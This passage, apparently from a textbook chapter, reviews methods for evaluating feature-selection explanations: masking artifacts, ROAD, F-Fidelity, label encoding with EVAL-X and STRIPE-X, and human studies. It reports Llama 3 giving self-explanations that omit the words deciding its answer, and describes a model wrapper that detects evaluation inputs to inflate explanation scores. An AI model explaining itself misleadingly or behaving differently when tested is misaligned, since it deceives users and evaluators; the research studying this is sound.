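Rong and colleagues measured how well a network can classify images from the positions of the masked pixels alone. They trained a network on masks for images from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, without any pixel values. For one explainer, the masks alone gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full photographs. When every missing pixel is replaced with the same value, a network can easily detect which pixels are missing, so retraining lets it learn from the mask.

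Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the replaced pixels hard to spot. It estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbor and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and then adds a little random noise. If the direct neighbors all have a value of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighboring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

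The altered images are close enough to real ones that ROAD scores the original model without retraining it. Rong and colleagues checked this by ranking eight explainers with and without retraining. When they removed the most important pixels first, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when mean values replaced the removed pixels. Evaluating one explainer took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

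ROAD is a good default for images, but it doesn't remove the preference for compact masks. In Song and colleagues' comparisons, Gaussian blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 cases. ROAD also relies on neighboring pixels having similar values. No comparable method works for text, because words such as *boring* and *film* can't be averaged to produce a word between them.

### Training on random masks

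Another approach is to make masked inputs familiar. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing. The masks don't come from any explainer, so they can't teach the model an explainer's habits, and one copy serves for every comparison. During testing, F-Fidelity removes a random part of the selection and never removes more of the input than the copy saw missing in training. If the input has d features, the selection has s, and training removed at most a share β, the share of the selection that it removes is

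α = min(α₀, βd/s),

where α₀ is the share the evaluator would like to remove.

For a 200-word review with β = 0.1, each test can remove at most 20 words. With α₀ = 0.5, the first test removes five of the ten words L2X selected. The second test would remove 95 of the 190 words outside the selection, but the limit reduces this to 20. With these settings, the model never receives the ten selected words alone, so the tests can't show whether those words are enough to produce the label.

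To check their method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explainer's maps, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. They then compared the expected order of the maps with the order each test produced. The table shows rank correlations when the tests remove important pixels first. Scores range from −1 for a perfect test to 1 for a test that ranks the maps exactly backwards.

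| Data and explainer | Plain deletion | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost exactly backwards on CIFAR-100. A simple bias towards smooth masks can't explain this, because noise makes masks less smooth. F-Fidelity did much better on these images, but it had no such advantage on short film-review sentences, where plain deletion also recovered the correct order.

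The fine-tuned copy is still a different model, though probably closer to the original than a network trained from scratch. Hase et al. and Madsen et al. avoid this mismatch by training the model itself on masked text before anyone uses or explains it. Madsen et al. leave half of each training batch intact and mask between 0% and 100% of the words in each text in the other half. This didn't reduce performance on any of their 16 datasets, though training took up to about twice as long. Because an explainer's masks aren't random, Madsen et al. also test statistically whether the inputs masked by each explainer resemble the training inputs. Hase et al.'s version lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Neither approach helps when an evaluator has to explain an existing model and can't change it. EVAL-X, from Jethani et al., instead trains a separate evaluation model on randomly masked inputs.

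### Filling the gaps with a generative model

A language model can fill the gaps in a masked review with plausible words. The evaluator generates many complete reviews, runs the classifier on each, and averages the predictions:

p(y | x_S) = Σ p(filling | x_S) × p(y | x_S, filling).

If the generator is perfect, this is exactly the quantity in the formal objective of instancewise feature selection, and the classifier receives only realistic text. The classifier does not need to be retrained.

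Real generators fall short of this. BERT might fill "the film was ___" with *great* in a negative review, which may partly explain why Hase and colleagues found poor accuracy with its proposals. They also considered the method to need too much computation for use during training. Cai and colleagues object that evaluators who use a generator can no longer control precisely what they remove.

Even with a perfect generator, the method would give credit to features that the model doesn't use, as observational Shapley values do. In the earlier example where the output is x1 alone, keeping only the correlated x2 would seem to preserve 80% of the output, because the generator infers x1 from x2. The method is therefore better suited to claims about the data than about the model.

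### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mainly on whether the claim concerns the data or the model:

| Data type | Claim about the data | Claim about an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Retrain with the selected words masked | Use a mask token or attention mask, and check the result on a copy fine-tuned on random masks |
| Images | Retrain with replacements based on neighboring pixels | Use ROAD, with blurred maps and random rectangles as baselines |
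| Tables | Retrain, which is often cheap | Draw replacements from the same column, or set the features by hand to realistic values |

The advice for tables rests on reasoning more than on experiments, since these studies tested their remedies on images, text and time series. An evaluator can then proceed as follows:

1. Run the cheap test with two different replacement values. If the explainers keep the same order, an expensive remedy is less urgent.
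2. If the order changes, count the training runs that each remedy needs. Comparing five explainers with ROAR at five levels of removal, with five runs each, takes 125. Fine-tuning on random masks takes one, and ROAD takes none.
3. If the model is still in development and the claim concerns the model, include random masks in its training, and explain and deploy that version.
4. After any retraining on an explainer's selections, train another model on the masks alone. If it predicts the labels well, the scores may reflect the positions of the features more than their values.

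L2X's film-review classifier is small and has no mask token, so the evaluator could fine-tune a copy on reviews with most words masked at random. The masks should often leave only about ten words, because the test inputs will contain ten. The evaluator would then compare L2X's ten words with ten random words on both the original classifier and the copy. If L2X's words beat the random ones by a similar margin on both, its success is unlikely to be due to the zeros that replace the masked words. If they win only on the original, L2X may have selected words that work well among zeros, and its 90.8% post-hoc accuracy would be weak evidence of how the classifier processes a complete review.

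## Detecting selections whose choice of features reveals the label

L2X's predictor trains on masks from its own selector, so it too can learn to predict labels from the positions of the selected features. Jethani and colleagues had L2X select a single pixel from each MNIST image, and its predictor classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. When they gave the same pixels to a network that had not trained on L2X's selections, accuracy fell to 11.4%, which is no better than always answering "1", since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones.

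The selected pixels contained almost no evidence about the digit. L2X's selector takes the whole image as input, and it had learned to pick different pixels for different digits, while the predictor had learned which pixel positions corresponded to which digit. This is called encoding, or information leakage. It undermines any score that rewards a selection for predicting the label, because the prediction may depend on which features were selected rather than on their values.

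### How a selector passes on the label

Joint training rewards the selector and the predictor for accurate predictions, however they achieve them. The position of one selected pixel among 784 can carry 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 bits (log2 10) needed to identify one of ten digits. The choice of ten words from 400 positions can carry 64 bits, and only one bit is needed to indicate whether a review is positive or negative.

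Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training can favor encoding even when it works perfectly. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and each selected feature incurs a penalty, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. If labels are uncertain, different selections can represent different probabilities, so one pixel might mean "probably a 3, possibly an 8". L2X uses a fixed k instead of a penalty, but a user who looks for the smallest k with good accuracy creates the same pressure to select few features. The single-pixel result came from such a search over six values of k.

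Encoding can be subtler than a code made of background pixels. Puli and colleagues describe a selector that highlights a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair color when a cold is likely. Neither feature is relevant, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis. In another example, a review contains "My day was terrible" and then calls the film "not great". A selector could use "not great" to determine the sentiment but highlight *terrible*, because that word is more strongly associated with negative reviews. The highlighted word looks like evidence even though it describes the reviewer's day.

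The selected features can also be relevant but incomplete. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selection that contains only the scan omits the troponin result that made the scan relevant.

### Why switch features go missing

Troponin is a switch feature, like x11 in Syn4 to Syn6. In Syn4, a selector can pick x1 and x2 when x11 is negative and x3 to x6 otherwise. The predictor can infer the rule from the set of features it receives, so selecting x11 as well would add a penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best jointly trained solution omits the switch feature whenever each branch uses a different set of features.

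Ellinson and colleagues proved a related result that doesn't require the branches to use different features. If only the range that a feature falls in matters, the selector can omit the feature whenever it is in one particular range, and the predictor can treat a zero as a sign of that range. In the café example, if 70% of days are at least 20°C, the selector can omit the temperature on those days with no loss of accuracy. In Syn4 to Syn6, x11 is equally likely to be positive or negative, so this strategy omits it half the time. INVASE selected x11 in about 51% of instances.

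That omission explains INVASE's true positive rates (TPRs) in the 2026 comparison. Suppose INVASE selects every relevant feature except x11, which it omits on one side of the switch. If that side has three relevant features, the TPR there is 2/3, and the average over both sides is (2/3 + 1) / 2, or 83%. With five relevant features, the average is (4/5 + 1) / 2, or 90%.

| Dataset | TPR if x11 is omitted when negative | TPR if x11 is omitted otherwise | Published TPR |
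|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| Syn5 | 83% | 90% | 83% |
| Syn6 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When Ellinson and colleagues added x11 back wherever INVASE had left it out, the TPR rose to at least 99.8% on all three datasets. INVASE must therefore have used x11 even where it left it out, because it couldn't have selected the other features correctly without it. L2X's 58% for x11, the switch feature, is weaker evidence of encoding, since its selections on Syn4 were close to chance overall.

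The 2021 study points to joint training as the cause. REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, so the predictor can't learn a code from the selector. Jethani and colleagues compared it with BASE-X, a control that uses the same optimization method and penalty but trains the two networks jointly. These are the results on Syn4:

| Method | Switch selected | TPR | FDR | AUROC, own predictor | AUROC, separate evaluator |
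|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 98.4% | 10.7% | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| BASE-X | 35.0% | 84.7% | 1.3% | 0.799 | 0.762 |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 0.803 | 0.740 |
| L2X | 24.3% | 78.5% | 22.0% | 0.752 | 0.742 |

REAL-X also selected the switch in every instance of Syn5 and Syn6, where its TPR was 96.7% and 93.5%. The other methods selected it in 24.5% to 61.5% of instances. However, REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than BASE-X or INVASE. On Syn4, INVASE scores best when evaluated with its own predictor and worst when evaluated with the separate evaluator.

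### Scoring with an evaluator trained on random masks

The separate evaluator comes from EVAL-X, which works as follows:

1. For each training input, hide every feature with a probability of 1/2, whatever the input or label.
2. Train a network to predict the label from the features that remain.
3. Run the selector on the test inputs and hide everything it didn't select.
4. Give the results to the trained network and score its predictions.

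Random masks contain no information about the label, so the network can't learn to predict the label from which features were selected. With enough data and flexibility, the network learns p(y | x_S) for every subset S, the distribution used to state the formal aim of instancewise feature selection. To test an explanation of a model rather than of the data, the evaluator trains the network to predict the model's outputs.

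On MNIST, the two ways of scoring gave very different pictures:

| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

A network that saw the full images reached 97.8%. BASE-X appeared to encode some 1s and 7s by selecting only a few pixels or none. INVASE had a different problem, selecting mostly the same pixels for every digit.

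REAL-X has an advantage in this test because its predictor trains in the same way as the EVAL-X network. The training masks are also a poor match for very small selections. Hiding half of 784 pixels at random leaves about 392, and in practice never leaves just one. A single pixel is therefore out of distribution for the evaluator, so the 11.4% is an unreliable estimate of what one pixel reveals. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because the value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits 96% of the time. For smaller gaps, the evaluator should train on masks that often leave about as many features as the selections contain.

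Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the synthetic data by training 2,048 networks, one for each subset of the eleven features. EVAL-X's AUROC was always too low, by at most 0.027. They report that the pattern among methods stayed the same, but INVASE and L2X swapped ranks on Syn4. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC between methods therefore doesn't reliably show which is better.

### A definition and a three-coin example

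Puli and colleagues define encoding precisely. Let E_S be 1 if the selector picks the subset S for an input, and 0 otherwise. A selection encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label y depends on E_S even when the selected values x_S are known. This means that

p(y | x_S, E_S = 1) ≠ p(y | x_S).

The left side is the prediction from the selected values and the fact that the selector chose them. The right side is the prediction from the values alone. The two can differ only if the selected values don't fully determine the selection and the selection provides additional information about the label. A selector that always picks the same features therefore never encodes, even if those features are useless for predicting the label.

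Puli and colleagues also call a test a weak detector if no encoding selection can get the best possible score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding selection scores above every encoding one.

Their example has three fair coins, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with 90% probability. If c = 0, it equals b with 90% probability. A selector that shows only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0 is encoding.

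Suppose the selector shows a = 1. Going by the value alone, label 1 has a probability of 0.7, because a decides half the time, giving 0.9, and is irrelevant the other half, giving 0.5. But the selector shows a only when a decides, so the true probability is 0.9. EVAL-X uses the 0.7, and its average log-likelihood is

0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44.

Showing c as well lets the evaluator predict the correct probability, 0.9, and gives a score of −0.33, the best possible. Always showing a gives 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or −0.61. EVAL-X ranks the encoding selection below the one that also shows c but above a selection that doesn't encode, so it is a weak detector but not a strong one. ROAR is not a weak detector either, because removing the deciding coin leaves a retrained model at chance, which gives the encoding selection ROAR's best possible score.

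To build a strong detector, Puli and colleagues measure the encoding directly. ENCODE-METER is the average mutual information between E_S and the label, given the selected values. In the example, someone who sees a = 1 is uncertain about the label by 0.611 (in natural-log units). Learning whether the selector chose a reduces this to 0.325 if it did and 0.693 if it didn't, or 0.509 on average. ENCODE-METER is the difference, 0.102. STRIPE-X then subtracts a multiple of it from the EVAL-X score:

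STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER.

With α = 20, the weight that Puli and colleagues used, the encoding selection drops to about −2.5:

| Coins shown | Accuracy | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding coin and c | 90% | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The deciding coin only | 90% | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | 70% | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | 50% | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

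With a perfect evaluator and two equally likely labels, a selection that doesn't encode can't have a STRIPE-X score below −0.69, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. The score is less useful for ranking selections. "Always c" beats "the deciding coin only", and so would an unrelated fourth coin, even though the encoding selection always contains the coin that decided the label. Reporting EVAL-X and ENCODE-METER separately makes sense because it lets readers distinguish selections of useless features from selections that contain relevant features but leave something out.

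The accuracy column shows why log-likelihood is necessary for EVAL-X. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 give the same predicted label, so leaving out c does not lower accuracy. Similarly, in the 2021 results on Syn4, EVAL-X accuracy was 68.6% for REAL-X, which always selected the switch, and 68.5% for BASE-X, which selected it about a third of the time.

### Encoding in images and in a language model's explanations

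Puli and colleagues also tested the scores on images made of four patches, with colors on the left and photographs of a cat or dog on the right. The label came from the top animal if the color was blue and from the bottom animal if it was red. For ROAR, the table gives the prediction loss after removal, so higher values are better for all three scores.

| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
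| The color and the deciding animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One of the color patches, depending on the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the predicted label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The deciding animal without the color | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The last three selections encode. ROAR scores two of them the same as the full answer, and EVAL-X ranks those two above the selection that always shows the bottom animal. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three below both selections that don't encode.

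REAL-X also encoded. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it chose the deciding animal without the color for every image. On simulated data similar to the coins, with a limit of one feature, it did the equivalent for at least 80% of inputs. REAL-X had a perfect record on the switch feature in 2021, but there it could select as many features as it needed. When only one feature is allowed, the deciding coin predicts the label better than the switch does, so even a perfect predictor trained on random masks leads the selector to encode. A tight limit on selection size can therefore cause encoding by itself, and an evaluator who finds encoding should first try a larger k.

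Language models can encode when they select words to explain their own answers. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "that is it" or by an instruction to swap the adjectives. The second sentence therefore determines which adjective describes the film. They asked Llama 3, a 2024 language model, for the sentiment about the film and for the words behind its answer. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but not the second sentence. Its selections scored −0.497 on EVAL-X and 0.114 on ENCODE-METER, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78.

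The prompt required Llama 3 to include all the words it had looked at but also to use as few words as possible, so the request for brevity may explain some of the omissions. Either way, a reader who saw only *hollow* would wrongly conclude that the rest of the review didn't matter.

### Inflated scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that both ERASER's scores and EVAL-X can reward explanations that deserve no credit. Their attack on ERASER changes the model and leaves the explanations alone. They trained a detector to recognize whether an input is a full text, only the selected words, or the text without those words. A wrapper around the model then responds accordingly:

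- For a full text, it returns the original model's prediction.
- For selected words, it gives the predicted label a probability of 1.
- For a text without its selected words, it gives that label a probability of 0.

On film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME, while the model's F1 on full reviews stayed at 92.4%. Scores rose even for random highlights. The paper reports identical figures for random highlights on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, so one of those rows is probably a misprint. But random highlights also improved on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, where comprehensiveness minus ERASER's sufficiency score, which can't exceed 1, rose from −0.29 to 0.47. The best method without the wrapper scored 0.11.

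An evaluator who tests an ordinary model has little reason to suspect such a wrapper. The risk is greater when a developer supplies both the model and its explanations and competes on these scores.

To test EVAL-X, Hsia and colleagues built selectors that use the classifier's predicted label but no information about how the classifier reached it. The simplest counts how often each word appears in training reviews with each label, then picks the words in a new review most strongly associated with the predicted label. They counted a selector as detected if EVAL-X accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the classifier's 92.5%. EVAL-X detected this selector when it picked one or five words, but not when it picked ten (83.7% average accuracy) or 100 (92.4%).

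Another selector from Hsia and colleagues searches for a single word that makes the evaluation network predict the desired label. With direct access to that network, the selector would match the classifier's accuracy exactly. With access only to similar networks that they had trained themselves, it still reached 84.0% accuracy with one word, compared with 89.0% for the matching predictor.

Puli and colleagues proved in reply that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score can't encode. The best score requires p(y | x_S) to equal p(y | x) for every input, so the selected values already give the correct probability and knowing the selector's choice adds nothing. The proof assumes that the evaluator knows the true probabilities and scores log-likelihood, whereas Hsia and colleagues used a trained network and measured accuracy and AUROC. In simulations, Puli and colleagues also found that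 several encoding selections matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC. The two papers are therefore compatible, but most evaluations are closer to the conditions Hsia and colleagues tested than to those the proof assumes.

Their word-counting selector would also be a useful baseline for L2X's film reviews. It uses no information about the classifier except its output, so if its ten words preserved the classifier's label as often as L2X's did, L2X's 90.8% would not be evidence that the classifier relied on the words L2X chose.

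### The cost of estimation error

EVAL-X and ENCODE-METER both depend on trained networks, and errors in those networks can reward encoding. In one example from Puli and colleagues, the label indicates whether two coins differ, and two other features are pure noise. Suppose the evaluation network wrongly predicts 1 when given only the first noise feature and 0 when given only the second. A selector that picks the first for label 1 and the second for label 0 then gets a perfect score without selecting either coin. Searching for high scores, as Hsia and colleagues did with their single words, is a good way to find such errors.

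To estimate ENCODE-METER, Puli and colleagues train another network to predict the selection from the selected values, sometimes with the label and sometimes without it. If the label improves these predictions, the selection encodes. Training and evaluation took only 20 minutes on one graphics processor for the cat and dog images, and under two hours for the Llama 3 test.

However, the estimates can be far off. In the cat and dog images, the color and the deciding animal fully determine the label, so a perfect evaluator would give them an EVAL-X score of 0, but the actual score was −0.34. For the selection that leaves out the color, ENCODE-METER should be about 0.22 if the network can recognize every animal, but the published scores imply an estimate of only 0.023. With α = 20, that still lowered STRIPE-X to −0.87, but with α = 10 the score would have been about −0.64 and the encoding would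 have gone undetected.

A large α magnifies errors in the other direction too. In the coin example, "always a" doesn't encode and scores −0.61, but an error of 0.005 in its ENCODE-METER would lower the score by 0.1, which puts it below the −0.69 threshold. Evaluators should run the whole procedure on a selection that can't encode, such as a fixed set of features, to see how far its ENCODE-METER estimate is from zero.

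ENCODE-METER is also hard to use when selections rarely repeat. Puli and colleagues kept only Llama 3's five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of the 10,000 reviews. L2X would almost never select the same ten positions in two film reviews, leaving too few examples of any selection to learn from. An evaluator could group the selections, for example by whether they include a negation, but would then miss any encoding within a group.

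### Selectors that avoid leakage

Hide&Seek replaces hidden features with random values, so its predictor can't identify them by looking for zeros. When Ellinson and colleagues tested Hide&Seek on Syn4 to Syn6, it selected the switch feature in a median of 100% of instances. The average stayed above 99.4% even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9.

Giving the altered inputs the same distribution as real ones isn't quite enough to prevent leakage, although Ellinson and colleagues argue that it would be. For example, let the label be a coin flip c, and let a and b be two other, independent flips. The selector never shows c. It shows a if a equals c, otherwise b if b equals c, and otherwise nothing. Fresh coin flips replace whatever it hides, and the altered inputs have exactly the same distribution as the originals. But the predictor receives a = b = 1 with probability 7/16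 if c = 1, and only 1/16 if c = 0. When it receives two 1s, the label is therefore 1 with probability 87.5%, even though the original a and b are independent of the label.

Training wouldn't favor this selector, because showing c works better. But the example shows that even when random replacement hides which features a selector chose, the selector can still choose values that point to the label. For instance, it might highlight *terrible* in a review that calls the film "not great".

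Oosterhuis and colleagues derived a condition that rules out leakage completely. The probability of a selection may depend only on the values of the features in it, not on the label or on any unselected feature. They illustrate a violation with two coins, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label. The selector shows the first coin if both are 1, the second if exactly one is 1, and nothing if both are 0. A predictor can always infer the label from which coin is shown, if any, although the selector hides 62.5% of the values.

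This condition is stricter than the definition of encoding. Suppose a selector chooses between two features according to the sign of a third, which is pure noise. Its choice reveals the sign of the third feature, which wasn't selected, and Oosterhuis and colleagues count that as leakage. It isn't encoding, because the choice reveals nothing about the label.

Their method, SUWR, meets the condition by revealing features in steps. The first step can't depend on the input, and each later step can depend only on the values already revealed. Every revealed feature stays in the selection. On Syn4, SUWR could reveal x11 for every instance and then either x1 and x2 or x3 to x6, which would be a perfect selection. It suits film reviews less well. L2X finds *boring* by scanning the whole review, but SUWR would have to choose its first position before reading any of the review, and every word it looked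 at would count towards the ten selected words.

*From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) addresses a related problem with images. A mask of evenly spaced pixels can hide 80% of a photograph without hurting accuracy, but it doesn't show which parts of the photograph matter. The paper's method, P2P, selects whole regions instead of pixels and reveals more of the image until the classifier is certain enough of some class. The stopping rule ignores which class that is, because waiting for a particular class would rely on a prediction made beforehand. P2P still trains its selector and classifier together and fills hidden regions with zeros, so the choice of regions could still encode the label.

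Evaluators can also use the condition from Oosterhuis and colleagues for a check that needs no extra training. They can keep the ten words that L2X selected from a film review, change some of the others, and run the selector again. If it picks different words, its first choice depended on words that it didn't show. L2X will often fail, because its selector reads the entire review. The most informative failures are those where changing a single unselected word, such as *not*, replaces most of the selection, because a reader who saw only the original ten words would not know that it mattered.

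## Asking people to judge from the selected features

People are useful judges of a selection because they can't read a code that a selector and a predictor developed together in training. L2X's own predictor could name a handwritten digit from a single pixel 96% of the time, which no person could do. For the film reviews, Chen and colleagues measured human accuracy, which they defined as how often people who see only the selected features give the same label as the model. Human accuracy can also be measured against the true label.

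### L2X's test on Mechanical Turk

Workers saw the ten words that L2X had selected from a review and inferred the review's sentiment. Across 500 test reviews, their judgement matched the classifier's label 84.4% of the time. In a second test, workers saw the single sentence that L2X had selected to explain the hierarchical LSTM, and their judgement matched that model's label 77.4% of the time. The seven-point gap is unlikely to be due to sampling, but it doesn't show that ten words serve readers better than one sentence, because the two tests used different classifiers.

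Chen and colleagues kept selected words together on the screen if they were neighbors in the review. This preserves phrases such as "not good at all", which would be hard to interpret as four scattered words. Vo and colleagues, who later ran a similar test, showed the selected words from each review as a plain list. One list ends with "far, not, not, only", and a reader can't tell what either "not" negates. Keeping neighbors together helps selectors that pick phrases, which seems fair because a real user would see the phrases too.

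Chen and colleagues also mixed the reviews from different explainers at random, so workers couldn't adjust to one method's selections. However, they published human accuracy only for L2X, so the 84.4% can't be compared with results for other explainers or for random words.

Averaging the answers of several workers raises the score. If three workers judge each review and each is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right with a probability of

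0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84.4%.

Individual readers could therefore be wrong a quarter of the time and still produce the published figure. Real workers who see the same misleading words tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain from averaging is usually smaller. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of workers per review.

The choice of label matters most where the classifier is wrong, which is about 10% of reviews. If people matched the classifier on 88% of the reviews it got right and 52% of those it got wrong, the overall rate would again be 84.4%. An evaluator should report the two groups separately, because users often want an explanation when the model has made a mistake.

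### Do ten words beat the whole review?

Chen and colleagues point out that 84.4% is higher than human accuracy on the original reviews, which they give as 83.3%. They took the 83.3% figure from *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which studies small changes to a text that cause classifiers to mislabel it.

With 500 reviews, the 95% margin of error on 84.4% is

1.96 × √(0.844 × 0.156 / 500) = 3.2 percentage points.

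The plausible range runs from about 81% to 88% and includes 83.3%. The second figure also has a margin of error. If it too came from 500 reviews, the margin on the difference would be 4.6 points, four times the gap of 1.1. The comparison is therefore no evidence that people do better with ten words. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap that small would require about 17,500 reviews for each condition.

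Even a reliable gap would be easy to misread. Someone who understood every review perfectly would agree with this classifier only about 90% of the time, because the classifier is wrong on the rest. People who see only ten words, chosen by a selector that has learned to predict the classifier's label, could agree with it more often than that. This can happen when the selected words misrepresent the review. Someone who read the whole Bollywood review would call it negative, but someone who saw only *classic* and *oscar* might call it positive, as the classifier did.

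### Neutral answers can change the winner

Some selections contain no sentiment, or as many positive words as negative ones. Chen and colleagues put such reviews in neither class when they computed accuracy, but they do not make clear whether they excluded these reviews or counted them as errors.

The test by Vo and colleagues shows how much this matters. They asked 30 university students to judge 50 film reviews from ten words each, with "Neutral / Can't decide" as a third option. They excluded neutral answers from each student's accuracy and reported the share of neutral answers separately. The last two columns below are recalculated from those figures and approximate because the published accuracies are averages over students.

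| Method | Accuracy without neutral answers | Share of neutral answers | Neutral counts as failure | Neutral counts as half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.1% | 8.4% | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 83.0% | 12.2% | 72.9% | 79.0% |
| LIME | 84.1% | 19.2% | 68.0% | 77.6% |

LIME leads L2X by one point in the published accuracies, which leave out neutral answers. If neutral answers count as failures, L2X's score is 83.0% × (1 − 0.122) = 72.9%, and L2X leads by five points. Leaving out neutral answers rewards a method for selections that give readers too little to judge from, because those selections don't count towards its average. A method could leave readers unable to judge 45 of the 50 reviews and still score 100% if they judged the other five correctly.

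AIM scores highest under every rule for crediting neutral answers. Half credit is a reasonable compromise, since a student forced to choose would guess right about half the time. L2X then leads LIME by 1.4 points, which is too small a gap to rank the two with 50 reviews. LIME comes out ahead of L2X only if a neutral answer earns at least 70% of the credit for a correct one, which is hard to justify.

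People probably gave neutral answers for LIME because of the words it selected. On these reviews, 37% of LIME's selected words were punctuation or common words such as *the* and *of*, compared with 13% for L2X and 8% for AIM. LIME also lists each word only once, so for a review that uses *worst* repeatedly, its selection contained the word once, while AIM's contained it three times.

Counting neutral reviews as failures could also lower the original L2X result. If 12.2% of the reviews in that test were neutral and Chen and colleagues dropped them, the result would fall from 84.4% to about 74%.

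Vo and colleagues scored the answers against the true label, but used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the model's label was the same. This makes the score unambiguous but excludes the classifier's mistakes, which were about one test review in seven. In one of their examples outside the human test, the classifier marked a favorable review of the film *Anatomie* as negative, and AIM selected *awful*, *unbearable* and *annoying*, among other words. A reader would probably answer "negative", which would count as correct against the model's label but wrong against the true label.

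Each student judged all three methods, one section at a time, and apparently saw selections from the same 50 reviews in each section. A student who recognised a review from an unusual name could reuse an earlier answer. Vo and colleagues randomised the order within each section, but don't mention varying the order of the sections.

### How well people do with random words

Neither test included random words as a baseline. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, included them at every length they tested. Their method, LimitedInk, uses L2X's sampling technique to select a fixed share of a text, with a preference for continuous phrases. They showed workers between 10% and 50% of the words in each of 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. The random selections were also made up partly of continuous phrases.

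When people saw only 10% of the words, they chose the model's label 61% of the time if LimitedInk had selected the words and 63% of the time if the words were random. LimitedInk did better than random selection when people saw more words. Its advantage was clear at 40%, where the F1 for negative reviews was 0.80, against 0.70 for random words. Accuracy began to level off at about that length.

Shen and colleagues describe the shortest selections as worse than random, but the data support only the claim that they are no better. Workers completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each, which gives roughly 585 answers for each of the ten combinations of method and length. The margin of error on a difference between two combinations is therefore at least five percentage points, well above the observed difference of two. The paper's significance test compares the labels people gave, coded as 1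 for positive and 2 for negative, not how often those labels were right.

The study's most useful contribution is its control over which versions of a review each worker saw. A worker who judged the same review at several lengths would gradually see most of its words. Shen and colleagues therefore divided 200 qualified workers into ten groups and the reviews into 20 batches. Within a batch, each group saw only one version of each review. They also replaced the hidden words with ellipses of random length, so the gaps didn't reveal how long the review was.

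We can't infer from these results how people would do with ten random words from an IMDB review, because the lengths and reviews differ. L2X would probably beat random words easily, but a test should still include them, since how good 84.4% is depends on whether random words give 55% or 75%.

### Asking experts to rank methods

Crowd workers can judge selections from film reviews, but few can read chest X-rays. Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to compare the selections of four methods on 50 randomly chosen X-rays. The model's task was to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the four selections in random order, considered which gave enough information for a diagnosis, and ranked them, with ties allowed.

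| Method | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 2.85 |
| L2X | 3.57 |

An average rank of 1.08 means that REAL-X came first or tied for first in more than 90 of the 100 rankings. Sampling error can't plausibly explain that result, at least for these two radiologists.

Ranking makes good use of scarce experts, because every X-ray yields a comparison of all four methods. But the experts only gave opinions about whether a selection was sufficient, and didn't have to make a diagnosis from it. Even the top-ranked selection may not have been good enough. The selections may also have differed in size, because L2X always chose ten patches, whereas a penalty determined the number for the other three methods.

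The result is also hard to interpret as evidence about the model. Doctors diagnose cardiomegaly by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest, so they will favor selections that mark the edges of both. A method that outlined the heart on every X-ray without using any model might have ranked very well, so it would be a more demanding control than random patches.

### Asking which of two explanations people prefer

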